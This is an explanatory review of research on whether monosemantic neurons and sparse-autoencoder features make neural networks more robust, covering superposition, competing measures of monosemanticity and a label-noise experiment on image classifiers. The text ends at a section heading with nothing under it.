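# Do monosemantic representations make neural networks more robust and better at generalising?

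## What are monosemantic features, and why might they help or hurt a model?

Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for that input. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single recognisable concept, such as French text or a dog's snout. Others are polysemantic and respond to a mixture of things with no evident connection. The distinction first mattered in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by breaking down their internal computations, because monosemantic neurons are much easier to explain. Researchers have since asked whether monosemantic networks also perform better, especially when their data are mislabelled, noisy, scarce or unfamiliar.

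Published studies disagree on whether monosemantic features help a model. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that classifiers built on monosemantic features withstand wrong labels and noisy images better than those built on ordinary ones, and they offer preliminary evidence of a similar benefit in language models. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) instead hypothesised that large models do well partly because fewer of their neurons are monosemantic. They designed a training method that suppresses such neurons and reported that it worked on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) disputed the evidence for that hypothesis, having found no consistent relation between size and monosemanticity across models of different sizes. They also found that training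 a given model on human preferences tended to increase monosemanticity, and they argued for encouraging it. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) contrast these last two papers and call the question unsettled.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. The network may represent it with one neuron or with a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The textbook example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

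Wang and colleagues formalise the definition by dividing all possible inputs into non-overlapping sets, one per concept. A neuron is monosemantic if it activates only on inputs from one set. The definition doesn't specify how large an activation must be to count or which concepts belong on the list. Earlier studies used between about 100 and 100,000 features. A neuron that responds to every kind of car is monosemantic if the list includes "car", but polysemantic if it includes only makes and models. Whether a neuron looks monosemantic also depends on whether one examines the inputs that activate it or its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron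 pushes the model towards the same next word, "John".

The usual explanation for why unrelated concepts share a neuron is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. In the smallest case, two concepts share one neuron. Let x₁ be how strongly "cat" is present in an image and x₂ how strongly "car" is, each between 0 and 1, and let the neuron's activation be h = x₁ − x₂. A later layer can read a positive h as cat and a negative h as car. This readout is correct for an image with only a cat at strength 0.8 (h = 0.8) or only a car at 0.6 (h = −0.6). If an image contains both at those strengths, h = 0.2, and the later layer wrongly reads a faint cat and no car. This unwanted effect of one feature on the readout of another is called interference.

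*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises this example with a model that most later arguments start from. The model has n features and m neurons, with m smaller than n. It compresses the feature vector x into activations h = Wx, then reconstructs the features using the transpose of the same matrix, as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and the product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how much features i and j interfere, which is zero when their directions are at right angles. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network with more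 features than neurons must either drop some features or accept interference.

Whether a dedicated or a shared neuron is better depends on how often the features occur. Suppose the cat and the car from the earlier example are independent, equally important, and each present with probability p. If the neuron serves only the cat, the network recovers the cat perfectly, but its best estimate for the car is the car's average value, so the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If the two share the neuron as above, errors arise only when both are present, and the expected error is p²/3. At p = 0.1, the error is about 0.031 for the dedicated neuron and 0.003 for the shared one. When both concepts are always present, the dedicated neuron is better, with an error of 0.083 against 0.333. The two arrangements have equal error at p = 4/7.

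The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained follow the same pattern. With five features and two neurons, a network keeps only the two most important features if all five are always present in training. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in opposed pairs like the cat and the car, and at 90% it stores all five. Storing the extra features requires the ReLU, which removes negative interference. A purely linear network cannot remove it, so it never gains by storing more features than it has neurons.

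Researchers again disagree about how closely real networks resemble the toy model. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay its author calls a working hypothesis, argues that the field misread the classic evidence from Inception v1, including the cat-and-car neuron. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, if one counts their positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a related model and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. It adds that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. If this is right, an experiment that compares "polysemantic" with "monosemantic" features is probably comparing two points on a scale, and the network may start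 out less polysemantic than the toy model suggests.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that recurs throughout this literature, is a network trained on the activations of another network. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of units, most of them zero for any given input. Its decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per active unit. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity, so only a few units are active for each input, and researchers hope that each unit will represent one concept. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 units in detail. Zhang and colleagues use a variant that keeps the K largest units and sets the others to zero. Fitting an SAE gives a different description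 of the original network's activations without changing the network. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs separate features incompletely and that their monosemanticity is unreliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE units do.

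A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. The experimenter freezes the network, passes labelled examples through it, and fits one weight per neuron for each class. The probe's score for a class, such as "cat", is a weighted sum of the activations, and the probe predicts the class with the highest score. Probes take little compute to train, and on a network that has already learned from a large unlabelled dataset, they often come close to the accuracy of full supervised training. An experimenter can train the same kind of probe on ordinary activations and on monosemantic ones and compare the results, though the comparison is not perfectly clean because an SAE usually gives the probe many more inputs. Probes need labelled examples, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual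 neurons could flag harmful text with no labelled training, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Kinds of robustness

"Robust" covers at least five different things in these papers, and the differences matter because the damage enters at different points.

To test the effect of label noise, Zhang and colleagues change each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other classes at random, and then measure accuracy on correctly labelled images. With 100 classes and a noise rate of 90%, a tenth of the cat images are still labelled "cat", while each wrong label appears on fewer than one in a hundred. The right label is therefore still about eleven times as common as any single wrong one, so a classifier can do well if it follows the overall trend, but not if it memorises individual examples.

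Input corruption degrades the test images but not the training images, for instance by adding random noise to every pixel. Natural distribution shift is a systematic change in the test data, as when a classifier trained on photographs is tested on sketches. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker chooses because it does the most harm. Random noise mostly misses the weak spots that an attacker targets, so resistance to one is poor evidence of resistance to the other. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks were much easier to attack once superposition had formed.

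The remaining kind concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. With few examples, the model may overfit, meaning it learns patterns specific to those examples. It may also lose earlier behaviour. For example, a chat model may stop refusing harmful requests after its owner trains it on an unrelated task.

A gain on one of these may not carry over to another. In Zhang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a probe on SAE features beat a probe on ordinary features by 11.2 percentage points when 90% of training labels were wrong, whereas the advantage on sketches was 0.9 points.

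### Two expectations

Even before any experiment, there was reason to expect monosemanticity to reduce accuracy, because a network that reserves a neuron for each concept has room for fewer concepts. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network that uses superposition probably performs as well as a monosemantic one several times its size, and that removing superposition would carry "a large performance cost". They add that the loss is large if the number of neurons is fixed, but that the real limit on a model is computation, and a design that uses computation only for active neurons might lose much less.

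Bricken and colleagues, from the same research group, also expected a large drop in performance when they set out to train monosemantic language models. They forced activations to be so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally common features, A to D, each indicating a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. So a training method can enforce sparsity, reduce accuracy and still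 fail to produce one concept per neuron. The polysemantic neuron's advantage in this example depends on the loss function that language models use for predicting words; under squared error, the two arrangements can have equal loss.

Separating concepts might instead help a classifier by giving it fewer accidental patterns to fit. Suppose some car images are labelled "cat". If cars have their own neuron, those images can distort the classifier mainly by raising the weight from the car neuron to the class "cat", while the many correctly labelled cars push that weight down. If cars and cats share neurons, the classifier has to tell them apart through combinations of many weights, some of which may happen to fit the mislabelled images. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that better separation makes monosemantic features less prone to overfitting, and that the classifier's boundary between classes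 moves less under noise.

A linear probe can undo any reversible linear mixing of its inputs, so if monosemantic features were only a remix of the ordinary ones, an unrestricted probe could fit exactly the same patterns with either set, including false ones. Any advantage must come from something else, such as a penalty on large weights, a short training run, or the information that a ReLU or a keep-the-largest-K rule discards. Discarding information could both help and hurt, because it can remove material that a probe would use to memorise errors but can also lower accuracy on clean data. The ImageNet-100 figures are at least consistent with this, since the SAE features gained 11.2 points under 90% label noise but lost 0.7 points when every label was correct.

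## How do researchers measure monosemanticity, and do the measures agree?

Testing whether monosemanticity improves robustness or generalisation requires a measure of how monosemantic a neuron is. The definition doesn't provide one, because it specifies neither the list of concepts nor the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as how closely a neuron's activations match class labels, how rarely it fires, or how well a written description predicts its behaviour. These proxies often give conflicting results for the same neuron, and at least one proxy in use, feature decorrelation, doesn't measure monosemanticity.

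### Measures based on class labels

When inputs are labelled, as in image classification, the most direct measure is semantic consistency. This is the share of a neuron's activating inputs that belong to their most common class, counting only inputs that activate it above some threshold. If there are N such inputs and N_c of them belong to class c, the score is the largest value of N_c/N. A neuron that fires only on cats scores 1, and one that fires only on cats and cars, equally often, scores 0.5.

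Class selectivity also accounts for how strongly the neuron responds. Let μ_max be the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its average activation on all other classes. A common form of the index is (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest). If activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0 for a neuron with no class preference to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class.

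The selectivity index averages over the other classes, so a second strong response barely lowers it when there are many classes. With 100 equally common classes, a neuron that fires at strength 1 on both cats and cars, and is otherwise silent, has μ_rest = 1/99 and a selectivity of 0.98, but a semantic consistency of only 0.5. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A neuron that fires at strength 1 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.82, but its semantic consistency is 0.01 if any activation above zero counts. Raising the threshold to 0.2 increases its semantic consistency to 1.

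Both measures also use classes in place of concepts. A neuron that detects fur and fires on 20 furry classes out of 100 responds to one recognisable thing, but its semantic consistency is 0.05 and its selectivity is 0.68. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, or only that the class labels are narrower than the concept it detects.

### The Monosemantic Scale

Wang and colleagues needed a measure computable during training and without labelled concepts. They reasoned that a monosemantic neuron's activation should stay near its average on most inputs, since any one concept is rare in a large dataset, and should move far from that average when the neuron's concept appears. Their Monosemantic Scale for a new activation z is φ(z) = (z − z̄)²/S², where z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activations on earlier inputs. This is the squared z-score, and computing it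 requires only a running mean and variance for each neuron.

The formula measures how unusual an activation is for its neuron, without checking whether the inputs that cause it share a meaning. Suppose a neuron takes the value a on a fraction q of inputs and zero on the rest. Its mean is qa and its variance is q(1 − q)a², so whenever it fires, φ = (1 − q)/q, which depends only on how rarely it fires. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores 99 each time, whether those inputs are all cats or a mixture of ten unrelated things. Because the deviation is squared, a neuron that is on for 99% of inputs also scores 99 when it is off. The average of φ over all inputs is about 1 for every neuron, so φ can flag particular activations, but its average cannot rank neurons.

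The table uses four invented neurons to show how much the measures can disagree. It assumes 100 equally common classes and, for semantic consistency, counts any activation above zero.

| Neuron | Semantic consistency | Class selectivity | Monosemantic Scale on a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on cats only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99 |
| Fires on cats and cars | 0.50 | 0.98 | 49 |
| Fires on 20 furry classes, including cats | 0.05 | 0.68 | 4 |
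| Fires strongly on cats, weakly on everything else | 0.01 | 0.82 | 99 |

The cat-and-car neuron scores higher than the fur neuron on all three measures, although only the fur neuron represents a single concept. So when Wang and colleagues suppress neurons that score highly on their scale, they suppress rare, large activations, some of which may belong to polysemantic neurons.

A different kind of measurement led them to their hypothesis. In Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, they used labelled text to find neurons for French and then switched one off. The loss rose mainly on French text, which is good evidence that the neuron is specific to French. The loss also rose less in larger models, which shows that those models rely less on that one neuron. This doesn't show that the neuron is less specific to French, since a larger model could have several monosemantic French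 neurons and perform almost as well with one switched off.

### Sparsity, weights and biases

Activation sparsity is a simpler measure. For an input that produces activations z₁ to z_d, it is the share of the d neurons whose activations are below a small threshold in absolute value. It describes how many neurons respond to an input, whereas monosemanticity concerns how many concepts a neuron responds to. Bricken and colleagues' models, in which only one neuron was active at a time, were as sparse as possible but still polysemantic.

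Yan and colleagues estimate sparsity from the variance across a layer's activations, reasoning that a few large values among many small ones produce a high variance. But the variance also grows with the overall size of the activations. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a variance of 0.19, while (2, 2, 0, 0), which is less sparse, has a variance of 1. A training method that only made activations larger would appear, by this measure, to make them sparser.

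It is also possible to estimate monosemanticity from the weights alone, without running any inputs. A neuron in a language model's MLP block, the part of each layer where researchers usually look for neurons, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Wes Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2023 multiplying the length of the neuron's input weight vector by its bias. The idea comes from an idealised case in which n features, no two of which ever occur together, lie evenly spaced around a circle. A neuron tuned to one feature also picks up its neighbours, at an angle of 2π/n, and it needs a negative bias to cancel them. The more crowded the circle, the more negative the bias must be. As Yan and colleagues give the relation,

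‖W_in‖₂ · b_in = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1).

The right-hand side falls from 0.33 for three features to 0 for four, −0.45 for five and −2.41 for eight, so a higher product suggests less superposition.

How informative the product is about a real neuron depends on how closely that neuron resembles the circle. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights quadruples the product without changing what the network computes. (In GPT-2, the older OpenAI model family on which Yan and colleagues used the measure, this rescaling only approximately preserves the computation, because GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU.) This is a reason to distrust comparisons between separately trained models. Yan and colleagues also distrust them, because such models differ in data and training. By this measure,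 the GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters were more monosemantic overall than the one with 355 million, but GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion, scored below them.

### Why decorrelation is not monosemanticity

Meta's Llama models have no bias terms, so the product cannot be computed for them. Yan and colleagues instead use feature decorrelation, which they define as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. For activation vectors z and z′, this is 1 − z·z′/(‖z‖‖z′‖). They computed it from the MLP activations for 1,000 texts from each of their datasets. To justify the measure, they start from the toy model of superposition and take a lack of correlation as a sign that the features' directions no longer overlap.

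Decorrelation more often means that different neurons are uncorrelated with each other, but this does not make them monosemantic. A small example, not taken from the paper, shows this. Suppose x₁ and x₂, the strengths of "cat" and "car", are independent with equal variance, and each has its own neuron. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives one neuron the value (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of x₁ and x₂, which is zero. The neurons are still uncorrelated, yet each now mixes both concepts. They also stay uncorrelated at any other angle, so a penalty on correlations does not favour the monosemantic arrangement.

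An extra constraint can provide that reason. For example, if activations cannot be negative, the second neuron cannot output (x₁ − x₂)/√2, which is negative whenever the car feature is stronger than the cat feature.

Monosemantic neurons can also be correlated. A neuron for cats and a neuron for whiskers will often fire together because cats have whiskers, and a strict decorrelation penalty would push the network away from having both.

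Yan and colleagues' measure is even further from monosemanticity, because it compares the activation vectors of different inputs rather than comparing neurons. Rotating all the vectors together does not change the angles between them, so a network with one concept per neuron gets the same score as a rotated copy in which every neuron mixes every concept. In a perfectly monosemantic network, two pictures that each contain only a cat would score zero because they would activate the same single neuron.

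The measure captures how much the model's responses differ between inputs, but its value can depend mostly on a component that all the responses share. For example, the activation vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a decorrelation of about 0.005. Subtracting 10 from every activation gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a decorrelation of 1, although neither neuron has changed what it responds to.

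Yan and colleagues also use a linear model to argue that uncorrelated activations and the absence of superposition occur together. In the model, Z = WX, where each column of X is an input and each column of Z holds the resulting activations. If the features' directions are at right angles, WᵀW equals a diagonal matrix D. They further assume XᵀX = I and conclude that ZᵀZ = XᵀWᵀWX = D.

The last step does not hold in general. Substituting D for WᵀW gives XᵀDX, which equals D only in special cases, such as when all the diagonal entries of D are the same. For example, if D = diag(1, 2) and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, which satisfies XᵀX = I, then XᵀDX has 1.5 in both diagonal positions and entries of size 0.5 off the diagonal.

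The argument would still fail if the algebra were corrected. ZᵀZ has one row and one column for each input, while the correlations between neurons are in ZZᵀ. The starting assumption, that WᵀW is diagonal, also rules out superposition but not polysemanticity. For example, if W is a rotation by 45 degrees, then WᵀW = I, but each neuron still responds to both cats and cars.

Yan and colleagues also try to validate decorrelation as a measure of monosemanticity by comparing it with the weight-and-bias product. Decorrelation rose in Llama-2 after training on human preferences, in a pattern they consider similar to the change in the weight-and-bias product in GPT-2. But each measure was applied to a different model, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the two would agree on the same neurons. The decorrelation penalty may well improve preference training, but a rise in decorrelation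 is not evidence that it does so by making neurons monosemantic. The content of the neurons would be more direct evidence, and Yan and colleagues also examine this by translating the most prominent neurons into words from the model's vocabulary.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders with the networks they describe

Most SAE research assumes that SAE units are more monosemantic than the coordinates they replace. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested this on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on DeepSeek-R1, with text labelled for part of speech, named entities, news topic, emotion or encyclopaedia category. For each concept, they listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on every list divided by the number on at least one. For the four parts of speech, the overlap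 was about 38% in Gemma itself and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 units. An SAE with 65,000 units had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets.

A shared neuron may still respond to different concepts at clearly different strengths, and an overlap count ignores this. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore added a separability score. Let f₁ to f_k be the distributions of a neuron's activations for k concepts, M the average of those distributions, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is

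D = √[ (H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)) / log₂ k ].

The score is 0 if a neuron's activations look the same for every concept, and 1 if each activation value identifies the concept that produced it. For the four news topics, the average score across neurons was 0.37 in Gemma, 0.65 in the smaller SAE and 0.71 in the larger one. The gain was smallest for emotions, where the score rose from 0.32 in Gemma to 0.43 in the smaller SAE and 0.45 in the larger one.

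Separability also measures something slightly different from monosemanticity. A neuron that took values near 1 for world news, 2 for sport, 3 for business and 4 for science would score a perfect 1, although it responds to all four. A neuron that fired at one fixed strength for sport and stayed at zero for the rest would score only 0.64 under the formula. Fereidouni and colleagues handle such neurons by assigning a 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to one concept. This rule is sensible, but it favours units that fire rarely, since their few activations may fall on a single concept by chance. Some of the SAEs' advantage may come from this.

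The same team also tried to erase one concept while leaving the others alone. They scored each attempt by the accuracy lost on the target concept minus the average accuracy lost on the rest. One method, which shrinks each activation according to the probability that the target concept produced it, worked better on SAE units than on Gemma's or DeepSeek's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the team silenced whole neurons instead, SAE units did better in only 19 of 40. If each SAE unit had responded to a single concept, silencing whole units should have been precise too. The result fits better with units that several concepts still share but activate at more distinguishable strengths.

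### Scoring written explanations

Most SAE units have no labelled concepts to compare against, so researchers usually have one language model describe the texts that activate a unit, and another predict from that description how the unit will behave on new texts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, show how this can go wrong with a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens (words or parts of words). In a random sample of 1,000 tokens, there is a 90% chance that the unit never fires. When that happens, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score, because the second model correctly predicts that the unit won't fire on any of the tokens.

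In their alternative, the judge ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the unit, where the true activations are low, medium and high. A judge who guesses is right one time in six. To check the method, they compared the correct description of each of 80 synthetic features with one that reversed the high and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test in which the judge estimates the approximate strength of each activation did so for 67, and tests in which the judge decides only whether the unit fires did so for at most 22.

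Zhang and Wang then applied the ranking test to more than 600 SAEs. They grouped the units by dominance, a unit's average share of the total activation. The judge ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of units and 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. But dominant units also did worse on synthetic data with known concepts and no language-model judge, so the judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the median SAE, the ten units that fire most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of the activation on each input, so an average that counts every unit equally can make an SAE look more monosemantic than the units that contribute most to its activation.

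Even the improved test does not measure how many concepts a unit represents. "Mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" accurately describes a polysemantic unit, and a judge who had that description could put every set of texts in order. A high score shows that a description predicts the unit's activity, but the description may cover more than one concept. Zhang and Wang treat such scores as evidence about monosemanticity that depends on how finely one divides concepts, which texts one samples, and which models write and judge the explanations.

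Scoring units one at a time also misses cases where several units divide one concept between them. In one SAE, Zhang and Wang found a unit that fires on definite articles and another that fires on possessives. The two rarely fire together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activations changed the output in almost the same way. Each unit could pass a test of monosemanticity, but an analyst who looked at only one would misjudge how the model represents what they share.

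### Are ordinary neurons already single-purpose?

Ordinary neurons also look more interpretable with better tools. In 2023, the rater in Bricken and colleagues' study gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project from the same year, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are "not yet understood". Qwen3-32B is a much larger model, so the change reflects different models as well as different methods.

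Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on the threshold. One neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines, so it looks less specific when weaker activations are counted. The tools can also make a neuron appear to have a second job when it doesn't. One tool used only the preceding text, so it didn't reveal that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller samples, judging by strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons did not combine unrelated jobs. This is a looser standard than having one job, since a neuron with several related jobs also meets it.

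Tigges and colleagues judge neurons by their role in the model's computation. They concentrate on strong activations because, in the related model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. A judge given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy contrast. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.

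Shone and Dunlap examine what neurons output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the model's running state, and they check which concepts that contribution contains. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron passes this test, but it would score badly on semantic consistency because its labels include software and scripture. Many neurons could therefore fire on unrelated inputs even if they rarely contribute unrelated concepts at once.

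In a late-November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) addresses the sparsity argument by reporting how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, but tracing a single prediction in them means reading far more neurons. This doesn't test the 90% estimate, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one job.

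The reply also raises a problem with measuring selectivity in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. A neuron there can look selective because it only receives certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering method instead of the models' own sorting, the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is also a mixture of experts, but its sorting depends much less on what the token is, and no one has yet run this check on it.

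These findings do not necessarily contradict the large advantage that Fereidouni and colleagues found for SAEs, because the two lines of work define "neuron" differently. Fereidouni and colleagues mean one coordinate of a layer's hidden state. Cammarata, Tigges and Shone and their co-authors study units inside the MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each value separately. Wang and colleagues note that such values are more likely to have independent meanings. Arora and colleagues also studied MLP neurons, and found them as sparse a basis as SAE units. An SAE can therefore improve greatly on hidden-state coordinates but much less on MLP neurons.

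The studies rest their claims on the following measures.

| Study | Measure | What a favourable result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Monosemantic Scale | An activation is rare and large for that neuron |
| Yan and colleagues | Input weight norm times bias (GPT-2 models) | The weights resemble those of a toy network with little superposition |
| Yan and colleagues | Decorrelation between inputs (Llama models) | Different inputs produce different activations |
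| Yan and colleagues | Variance across activations, as a proxy for sparsity | Activations are uneven, or simply larger |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Overlap of the 80 most active neurons; separability score | Concepts share fewer neurons, or activate them at distinguishable strengths |
| Zhang and Wang | Ranking texts from a written explanation | A description predicts how strongly a unit fires |
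| Cammarata | Share of neurons with one main job | An analyst can see one purpose in a neuron's activity |
| Tigges and colleagues | Roles in the model's computation; tests of written descriptions | A neuron has few roles, and a short description predicts its strong activations |
| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts in a neuron's output | A neuron's contribution has one theme, whatever made it fire |
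| inneratom-ai | Neurons needed per token at a fixed rise in loss | A model relies on few neurons at a time |

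## Do monosemantic features make image classifiers more robust?

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, on a small image network. Classifiers trained on more monosemantic features performed much better with wrong labels than those trained on ordinary features, and slightly better on noisy or unfamiliar images. But monosemanticity may not be the cause. Both methods the researchers used to make features monosemantic also limit how much a classifier can memorise, and almost anything that limits memorisation should help when labels are wrong.

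### Two ways to get more monosemantic features

All the experiments use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and two datasets with 100 classes each: ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny. The network first learns without labels, by contrastive learning. The training procedure makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to give these copies similar features and to give different photographs dissimilar ones. If x and x⁺ are two copies of one photograph, x₁⁻ to x_M⁻ are copies of M others, and f(x) is the list of features for x, the loss is

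L = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ],

averaged over the training images. It falls when matching copies have a larger dot product or non-matching ones a smaller dot product.

Since the features enter this loss only through dot products, rotating all of them together leaves it unchanged, and training has no reason to prefer one concept per neuron. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) removes that freedom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, proposed passing the features through a ReLU and then computing the same loss. (Yifei Wang and Qi Zhang are the lead authors of both this paper and the robustness study. The Monosemantic Scale comes from a different Wang.)

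The non-negativity constraint prevents cancellation. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use the first neuron, but their dot product is zero because the second neuron's contribution cancels the first's. Without negative values, two images can have a dot product of zero only if no neuron is active for both. Pushing unrelated images apart therefore pushes them to activate different neurons. In the NCL paper, about 90% of neurons were at zero for any one image.

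Wang and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised case, the best NCL features have exactly one neuron for each hidden class in the data. A hidden class may be narrower than a label, such as a breed when the label is "dog". The proof uses a squared version of the loss. It assumes that matching copies are independent draws from one hidden class, that each hidden class has at least one image that belongs only to it, and that there are as many neurons as hidden classes.

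The second method keeps the pretrained network unchanged and fits an SAE to its features. The SAE has 2,048 units, and only the 256 largest stay active for each image. The probe then takes the SAE's units as input. SAEs usually give a probe more inputs than the ordinary features would, but here the number is the same because the ordinary features also consist of 2,048 numbers.

During contrastive learning, a small two-layer network called the projector sits between ResNet-18 and the loss. Practitioners usually discard it after pretraining because the features before it give better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues keep it because NCL's constraint applies to its output, and this choice turns out to matter a great deal.

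### Wrong labels

They froze the pretrained network, trained linear probes for 50 passes through the data at several rates of label noise, and tested the probes on correctly labelled images. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Dataset and features | No noise | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
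| ImageNet-100, NCL | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100, NCL | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |

(An appendix gives 50.5 for NCL on ImageNet-100 at 60% noise. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint has 60.6, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.)

Even with 90% label noise, the right label remains the most common one for each class. Suppose each class has 1,300 training photographs, as is typical in ImageNet. The images labelled "cat" then include 130 cats and about 12 images from each of the other 99 classes, or some 1,170 in total. A probe that learns what the images labelled "cat" most often have in common will learn to recognise cats, but with 2,048 adjustable weights per class it can also fit accidental patterns among the other 1,170, which lowers its accuracy.

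Zhang and colleagues spread their labelling errors evenly over all classes, which makes the errors easier to resist than many real ones. People tend to confuse classes that look alike, and if they label 60% of lynxes "cat", the wrong label is more common than the right one. A classifier that learns the most common label for lynxes would then learn the mistake. The results therefore do not show how well monosemantic features work when errors occur mostly between similar classes.

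The gains at realistic noise rates are also much smaller than the headline figures. On ImageNet-100, NCL beats ordinary features by 0.8 points when 2% of labels are wrong and by 2.2 points when 10% are.

On CIFAR-100, NCL features score 1.8 points lower than ordinary ones when all labels are correct, but their score rises from 52.8% to 54.2% when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels carry no useful information, so the most likely explanation is that the probe was overfitting the clean labels and a little noise reduced the overfitting. If so, these probes were not well tuned, and part of any difference between them may come from the training settings.

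### Noisy and unfamiliar images

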